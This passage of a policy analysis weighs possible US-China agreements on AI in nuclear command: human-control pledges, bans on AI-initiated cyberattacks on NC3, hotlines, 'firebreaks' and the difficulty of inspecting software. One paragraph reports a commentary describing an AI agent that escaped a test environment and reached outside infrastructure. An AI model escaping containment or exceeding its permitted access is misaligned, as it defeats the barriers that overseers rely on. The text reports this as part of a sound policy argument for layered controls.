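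China would give up more by promising not to attack American NC3, for reasons unrelated to early warning. According to the US Department of Defense, Chinese military texts emphasise cyber operations against an enemy's command, communications and surveillance systems early in a conflict. Some of those systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so the promise could protect targets that the military would want to disable in a war over Taiwan. A promise that ruled out only attacks that a machine starts by itself would restrict the military much less.

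Some limits on AI in early warning would disadvantage China much more than others. A general ban would do so the most, because it would take away the tools that might make the short timetable workable. It would also be hard to confine to nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom find that Chinese military writing on detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft is mostly about air defence, and *The Science of Military Strategy* includes both under "strategic early warning". A ban that used the Chinese term could therefore restrict the software that protects airfields and ships.

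Requiring confirmation from both satellites and radars would let China keep its AI but give its leader less time to decide. In the earlier timetable, he would have about four and a half minutes instead of 21. Against a missile from a nearby submarine, he might have none. Officers who doubt that the silos would survive an attack would see the lost time as a sacrifice, even though the requirement would make a mistaken launch far less likely.

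A less demanding rule would require separate assessments of the satellite and radar data, made with different software, alongside any combined assessment. Computers can produce all three at once, so officers would lose almost no time and could see when the sensors disagreed. The rule would prevent fewer accidents than mandatory confirmation because the leader would not have to wait for the sensors to agree. But the military would have good reason of its own to want it, since a commander with four minutes to decide would presumably want to know if only one of the two sensors had detected anything.

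## Which agreements could overcome these obstacles

For China to accept an agreement on AI in nuclear command, Xi has to be able to present it as something other than a concession to Washington, the PLA has to keep the software and secrets it considers essential, and the officials negotiating it have to feel safe doing so. Washington has to want the agreement too. The six measures below differ widely in how many of these conditions they meet.

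| Measure | What China would have to do | Main obstacle in China | What Washington would have to give | Could anyone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pledge by the five recognised nuclear states | Repeat the Lima promise | Hardly any | Its broader 2022 wording | No, but the pledge forbids little |
| Shared definition of human control | Explain which steps need a person | Military secrecy and the value of ambiguity | Its preferred term, "human judgment" | Only the wording, not the practice |
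| Ban on AI-initiated cyberattacks on NC3 | Have a person order every such attack | The PLA's wartime plans | The same freedom for its own cyber forces | Barely |
| Ban on nuclear warheads on uncrewed platforms | Give up a future option | Few, unless the ban covers conventional drones | The same option | Partly |
| Hotline or incident notification | Staff it and let the staff answer | Officials who wait for instructions from Xi | Prompt warnings about American accidents | Yes, with test calls |
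| Limits on decision support | Restrict its warning software | Secrecy, distrust and the PLA's need for speed | Software that US Strategic Command wants | Not without inspecting the command system |

### Promises about who decides

The easiest step would be a joint promise by the five recognised nuclear states that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues observe that the five broadly and implicitly accept this norm but have never declared it together at a high level. France, Britain and the United States made the promise in 2022 and China made it in Lima, so a joint pledge would mainly add Russia, which has no clear official position. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical", but this was a comment on the technology and leaves Russia free to change its mind.

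China would give up nothing new, and it would join a group instead of following Washington. The United States would have to settle for the short Lima wording. Washington has already asked for something similar. Paul Dean, a State Department official, told a press briefing that the United States would welcome the same pronouncement from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*.

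Xi, Trump and Putin had an ideal opportunity to make the pledge in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their declaration. In its fourth and final point, the three leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They do not mention AI. The pledge would have committed Xi to nothing that he had not already promised Biden, so his reluctance is an unlikely explanation for the omission, and perhaps nobody proposed including it.

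Su and colleagues report that officials from some countries without nuclear weapons have raised a different objection in closed meetings, that a promise of human control could make it seem legitimate for humans to use nuclear weapons. This objection was part of the reason Washington dropped the sentence on human control from its 2023 declaration. The five nuclear states could avoid the problem by making the pledge among themselves.

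A shared definition of human control would be more useful but much harder to agree on. It could draw partly on UN discussions of autonomous weapons. In a 2024 UN report, governments said that human operators need enough information about a weapon and its surroundings, and must be able to exercise judgement, limit its targets and switch it off. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes that, at a minimum, leaders making nuclear decisions must know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

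China could probably accept every part of that minimum except the requirement for enough time. Labelling an AI assessment only changes the briefing, but a right to enough time would conflict with early-warning counterstrike, which might leave China's leader only a minute or two to decide if a missile came from a nearby submarine. The United States keeps the option of launching under attack, so its generals might object too. A definition that covered information and authority but not time would have a better chance of being accepted, but it would leave out the condition that matters most in a crisis.

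The vocabulary is also a problem for Washington. In the talks on autonomous weapons, American officials largely avoid the word "control" and speak of "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. Their nuclear policy is stricter, but they may not want a nuclear definition that other countries could apply to conventional weapons. Russia rejects the idea of "meaningful" control altogether, so China and the United States would probably find it easier to write a definition without Russia.

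### Cyberattacks and uncrewed weapons

Jiang and Sisson propose a rule against AI initiating attacks on nuclear command. Generals could keep planning attacks on nuclear command as long as a person ordered them, so the PLA could accept this rule more easily than a ban on all such attacks. The rule would also give China some protection, because a small nuclear force depends on its orders getting through.

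The difficulty is deciding who initiated an attack. If a commander authorises an operation in January and software chooses the moment to strike in March, governments could disagree about whether the commander or the software initiated it. Spying causes a similar problem. Su and colleagues describe a dialogue in which Chinese and American experts listed dangers to stability, including espionage against NC3 and attacks by third parties that want to provoke a conflict. A country that finds foreign code in its command network can't easily tell whether the code is there to copy data or destroy it, let alone whether a person or a program put it there.

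The rule would therefore depend on what each military did inside its own systems. A European Leadership Network commentary mentions a recent breach in which an AI agent built by the American company OpenAI escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. It does not claim that such an agent could penetrate nuclear command, but concludes that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough without layers of barriers around the model. A government could sincerely promise that its AI would never start an attack and still break the promise by accident.

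Su and colleagues suggest a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as a concrete, near-term goal, since no such system is thought to be in operation. China and the United States would each give up a future option, but Russia has more to lose because of its Poseidon torpedo, so the other two might have to start without it.

How easy this would be depends on the scope of the ban. A state could evade a narrow ban by calling its armed drones conventional, so Su and colleagues think the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. A large underwater drone that the PLA built to hunt submarines might then break the rule because it had room for a nuclear warhead. A general willing to give up nuclear drones might refuse to give up an anti-submarine drone.

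Compliance would be easier to check than it would be for any rule about software. Satellites can photograph a drone submarine in port, and an inspector with a radiation detector could look for a warhead without learning how China's leader sends his orders. Beijing has resisted that kind of openness about its nuclear forces, but these checks would be less intrusive than inspecting NC3.

The two militaries could also start with rules about behaviour. CNAS (2024) drafted confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems and tested them in a tabletop exercise about a hypothetical crisis. It considered, among other things, what information countries should share and how they might report accidents and near-accidents. China accepted similar rules in 2014, when it joined the United States, Russia and France in a voluntary code for unplanned encounters between ships in the western Pacific. The code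 did not limit the number or type of ships that countries could build.

### A hotline that somebody answers

The incident channel is the only measure in the table that both governments have agreed to set up. China's foreign ministry also listed it among the results of the September summit, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The newspaper quotes Stephen Wu, an investor, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and "who sits at each end". Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

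Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Such warnings are better suited to a commercial AI agent breaking into a foreign network than to a fault in a missile-warning system. A warning about nuclear command would also have to reach military officers, over whom the economic officials who prepared the dialogue have no authority.

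According to War on the Rocks, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a crisis hotline in 1963, which Washington used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two countries also agreed to establish Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. The United States and Russia extended the centres' role to cyber crises in 2013.

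The 1987 model would probably suit China better. Chinese officials are reluctant to answer a call in a crisis before the leadership has decided how to respond, but a permanent office could send routine notices under rules that Xi had approved in advance. An officer could then report a failed test without anyone having to decide what it meant politically. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. The European Leadership Network recommends testing hotlines regularly, which would also make compliance easy to check because an unanswered test call would be obvious.

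Chinese officials who proposed a staffed nuclear channel would have some political cover, because they could cite Xi's own words. In Shenzhen he called for open communication channels and mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. Washington would have to accept some embarrassment, because American companies build many of the most advanced models and the US government would be telling Beijing about those models' failures.

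### Limits on decision support

Limits on AI decision support would face every obstacle in China. The PLA would have to restrict software that could give Xi more time to decide, and then explain the restriction to the United States, the country it fears most. Chinese experts would take a risk by recommending the limits, and Xi might have less information in a crisis. The United States would also have to give up software that its commanders want for the same reasons.

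A narrower rule could restrict what the software is connected to instead of what it does. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", barriers in a command system that block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. For example, a program could report a suspected launch but be unable to raise the alert level or send an order to a missile base. China could keep its fast warning software, and the firebreak would protect the control over his forces that Xi already values. A firebreak would not stop a leader from believing a false report, so it would have to be combined with another safeguard, such as separate assessments of the satellite and radar data.

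Each government could build firebreaks without waiting for the other, and Beijing might prefer this because it would not have to describe its own. The United States would then gain some safety but no reassurance, because it would not know whether China had built any.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms-control inspectors have usually counted large objects such as missile silos, which are hard to hide. A program that assesses missile warnings can fit on a disk, and the building that houses it looks the same in satellite images whether the program advises a general or makes decisions in his place.

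If China promised that AI would never be the only source of an attack warning, and let American inspectors into a command centre to check, the inspectors could examine the software there. But the PLA could keep a different version at another site and switch to it in a crisis. Engineers could also install an update soon after the inspectors left.

A digital fingerprint would solve part of the problem. It is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. China could give the inspectors the code without showing them the program, and they could compare it on later visits to confirm that the file was the same. But they would not know what the file did or whether the command centre used it.

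Even if inspectors had the right program and understood it completely, they could not be sure that China was complying, because whether AI is the only source of a warning depends on what officers do with its output. Officers could break China's promise by acting on an alert in a crisis without waiting for radar to confirm it, and the software would be the same as if they had waited.

Inspectors would also learn which sensors feed the system, how strong a signal must be to trigger the alarm, and how long an alert takes to reach the leader. An attacker could use this knowledge to stay below the alarm's threshold, feed the sensors false data, or strike before an order to retaliate could go out. This would worry China more because its arsenal is smaller, but the United States would also be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors examine US Strategic Command's computers.

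### What the two sides could exchange

The two governments could still tell each other how they intend to use AI without describing their equipment. In an exchange on doctrine, each could list the steps it reserves for humans and say whether its officers must label an AI-generated assessment when they brief the leader. The European Leadership Network suggests starting with voluntary exchanges on national principles for human control, along with notification of exercises that involve autonomous systems.

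They could also compare testing methods. A Chinese engineer could explain how his institute looks for false alarms without revealing how many it found. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that commercial companies developed much of this technology, so its standards and testing practices are already partly public. Negotiators could refer to these without discussing classified programmes. China would want a say in which standards are chosen, since it suspects that American ones are meant to hold it back.

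Procedures for handling failures may be the most useful subject. Each side could explain what a duty officer does when satellites indicate an attack but radars do not, who can switch off a faulty system, and what replaces it. The United States conducted a fail-safe review of its nuclear forces in 2022 and could share the review's questions without the answers. Su and colleagues compare such cooperation to earlier work on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. A country can explain how these devices work without revealing its codes.

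Neither side could verify what it was told, and China could describe an excellent procedure that its units ignored. But to describe any procedure, Chinese diplomats would first have to get an answer from the PLA, which might make them less likely to give false assurances in good faith. Regular exchanges also create expectations, so if China had announced its exercises for five years and then stopped, American officials would have an early sign that something had changed.

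### Confidence-building or formal commitments

Specialists disagree about whether such exchanges should replace arms control or prepare for it. Erica Lonergan, an American security scholar, argues in War on the Rocks that they should replace it, at least for now. In her account, the great powers have little interest in new treaties and are reluctant to give up uses of AI whose military value they cannot yet judge. AI also has so many civilian and military uses that cheating would be hard to detect, and governments do not want to disclose what they have.

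Lonergan acknowledges that governments can easily abandon confidence-building measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European transparency agreement. She also acknowledges that negotiators may come to value the talks for their own sake and lose sight of what the talks could achieve. She still thinks better communication in a crisis is usually an improvement on none.

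Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, wants governments to commit formally to human control, ideally in a binding agreement. In the association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), he calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". He would also require military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and their steps to reduce the risks, with checks by independent auditors.

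His reporting proposal seems fairly realistic, because China already describes its nuclear command in general terms in its national report under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and could add a paragraph on AI without creating a new procedure. The paragraph would probably be vague at first, but other governments could ask about it at each conference. Independent audits would be harder. They would raise all the problems of inspecting software, and it is difficult to think of an auditor that both the PLA and the Pentagon would admit to their command centres.

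Perry World House is more hopeful than Lonergan about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. It doubts that governments can adapt Cold War treaties to three nuclear powers with so many disputes, but thinks nuclear diplomacy could benefit from the wider interest in making AI safe. It also argues that the speed of AI development is less of an obstacle than people claim, because militaries take years to absorb a new technology into their training and routines. An agreement would therefore not become obsolete each time a company released a better model.

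This is a good answer to the worry that rules cannot keep up, but a weaker one to Lonergan's point about reluctance. A general who expects AI to give him an advantage in ten years has a reason to refuse limits today, and slow absorption only delays that advantage. Perry World House can also point to little success so far, and says only that there "might be" greater potential in this area.

Lonergan's approach fits best with what Beijing has accepted since 2023, but governments may not have to choose between her approach and Kimball's. In Rome in July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts called for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. The European Leadership Network takes that call seriously and recommends starting confidence-building measures while governments negotiate. However, China might refuse harmless exchanges if American officials described them as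 the first step towards inspections.

### Whether vague promises are worth having

All of these approaches begin with a declaration, and critics object that a declaration without definitions lets both sides claim compliance whatever they do. Su and colleagues cite experts who say that without benchmarks, such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety." Beijing could say a human had made the decision even if Xi had only a minute to approve a machine's recommendation, and Washington could say the same about its own system. A declaration might even do harm if it persuaded both governments that they had dealt with the problem.

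Defenders can reply that even a vague rule clearly excludes some systems. A machine that launches missiles after losing contact with the leadership would clearly contradict the Lima statement, and an official who opposed such a machine could cite Xi's own promise. Governments may also be more willing to define a principle after accepting it, because they have already made the concession and only need to negotiate the details.

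The first part of the reply is convincing, although neither country is known to have wanted such a machine. The second part has not worked so far. Two years after Lima, the United States and China still have no shared definition, and their officials are not known to have held talks on one. A new declaration would be more valuable if it set a date for experts to meet and define its terms. This would require little of Beijing and would make it obvious if the process stalled.

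### American reluctance

In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop both for informing a president's nuclear decision and for executing it, and Congress backed the principle in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. In 2023 members of Congress introduced a bill to prohibit using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. A White House memorandum of October 2024 recommended thorough safety testing of AI models. None of these measures keeps AI out of early warning or decision support, even where they require a human to be involved.

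It is also unclear how firmly the Trump administration stands by the 2022 promise. The Arms Control Association reports that the Defense Department is conducting a "nuclear strategy review" instead of a formal posture review, so the next document may not repeat the promise. Elbridge Colby, who leads the review, wants the president to have more credible options for regional nuclear war. American planners would probably find decision-support software more attractive if they had more options to compare in a short time.

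Trump is willing to talk about AI but may not accept limits on it. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him "more leeway" to approve discussions, but that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Even American advocates of an agreement promise that it will not restrict the military much. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) recommends measures that prevent accidents without "unrealistic constraints" on military innovation. Kimball says the administration has failed to engage constructively with China or Russia on nuclear weapons since New START expired.

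Washington could make several small concessions by accepting the Lima wording, describing its fail-safe review and letting China share the credit. Addressing China's main fears would require much larger concessions. Kimball suggests that nuclear states agree that the sole purpose of their nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, which is close to the no-first-use promise that Beijing has sought for decades. Washington might also have to limit its search for Chinese missiles, but it is working to improve that search instead. Su and colleagues cite a December 2023 test in which the United States, Britain and Australia used AI to process sonar data for tracking Chinese submarines.

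American reluctance alone would prevent a limit on decision support. Washington does not want to offer a strict limit, so China has probably never had to decide whether it would accept one. Chinese officials can therefore call for prudence in public with little risk that the United States will ask them to restrict their warning software.

### Where to negotiate, and under what name

Talks between China and the United States alone are the best place to settle details, since only two militaries have to agree and Russia cannot object to the wording. They are also the hardest option politically for Beijing, which could look as if it were giving in to American pressure and has already suspended such talks over Taiwan. An agreement is politically easier for Beijing when the two presidents announce it together, as Xi and Biden did in Lima.

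The five recognised nuclear states already meet to discuss reducing nuclear risks. China has been more open to arms-control proposals in this group, where it is not negotiating one-on-one with Washington. The European Leadership Network suggests that the five agree on a list of AI topics to discuss, including how humans stay in control, how governments notify each other of incidents and how warning systems should handle AI-generated assessments. The group leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, but their absence matters less for a pledge meant mainly to add Russia.

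Beijing would probably find a UN agreement the easiest to accept politically, because it wants the UN to play the central role in writing rules on new technology. Su and colleagues suggest a UN study of which risks worry governments most, and later a Security Council declaration to reinforce national promises. China could veto anything it disliked in the Council. However, the UN is a poor place to discuss how a warning system fails, because it moves slowly and involves many countries, few of which have any experience of the subject.

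The name of the talks may matter as much as the place. "Arms control" is the hardest label for Beijing to accept because it leads to questions about the number of warheads, but it is the one Trump prefers. In Shenzhen he spoke of reducing "the number of nuclear weapons on Earth", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). In their declaration, the three leaders promised only to reduce nuclear "risks", which is much easier for China to accept. EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) noted that nobody announced a timetable or a means of verification.

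The label "AI safety" poses little political difficulty for Beijing. Xi uses similar language himself, and disputes over Taiwan and chips have not stopped the AI dialogue so far. But the label also makes it easy to leave out nuclear weapons. Officials could spend years discussing stolen models and criminal hackers, which are real problems, without ever inviting anyone who knows how a missile warning reaches the leader.

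Framing a proposal as "preventing nuclear war" avoids that weakness. Xi said in Shenzhen that "every effort must be made to prevent nuclear war", so the proposal would appear to support his own policy. Chinese diplomats might answer that the best way to prevent nuclear war is for Washington to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. American negotiators would then need to keep the conversation on AI, perhaps by agreeing to discuss both subjects without making one conditional on the other.

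The five nuclear states could make the basic pledge as a step to prevent nuclear war. China and the United States could set up the hotline through their AI dialogue if each added military officers to its delegation. Their experts could also use that dialogue to work on definitions and failure procedures. The new three-way dialogue on nuclear risks could also take up the pledge, but the Shenzhen declaration sets no date for the dialogue and does not specify who will attend. A Chinese delegation without anyone from the PLA could repeat the Lima sentence there but could not explain how it would apply in a command centre.
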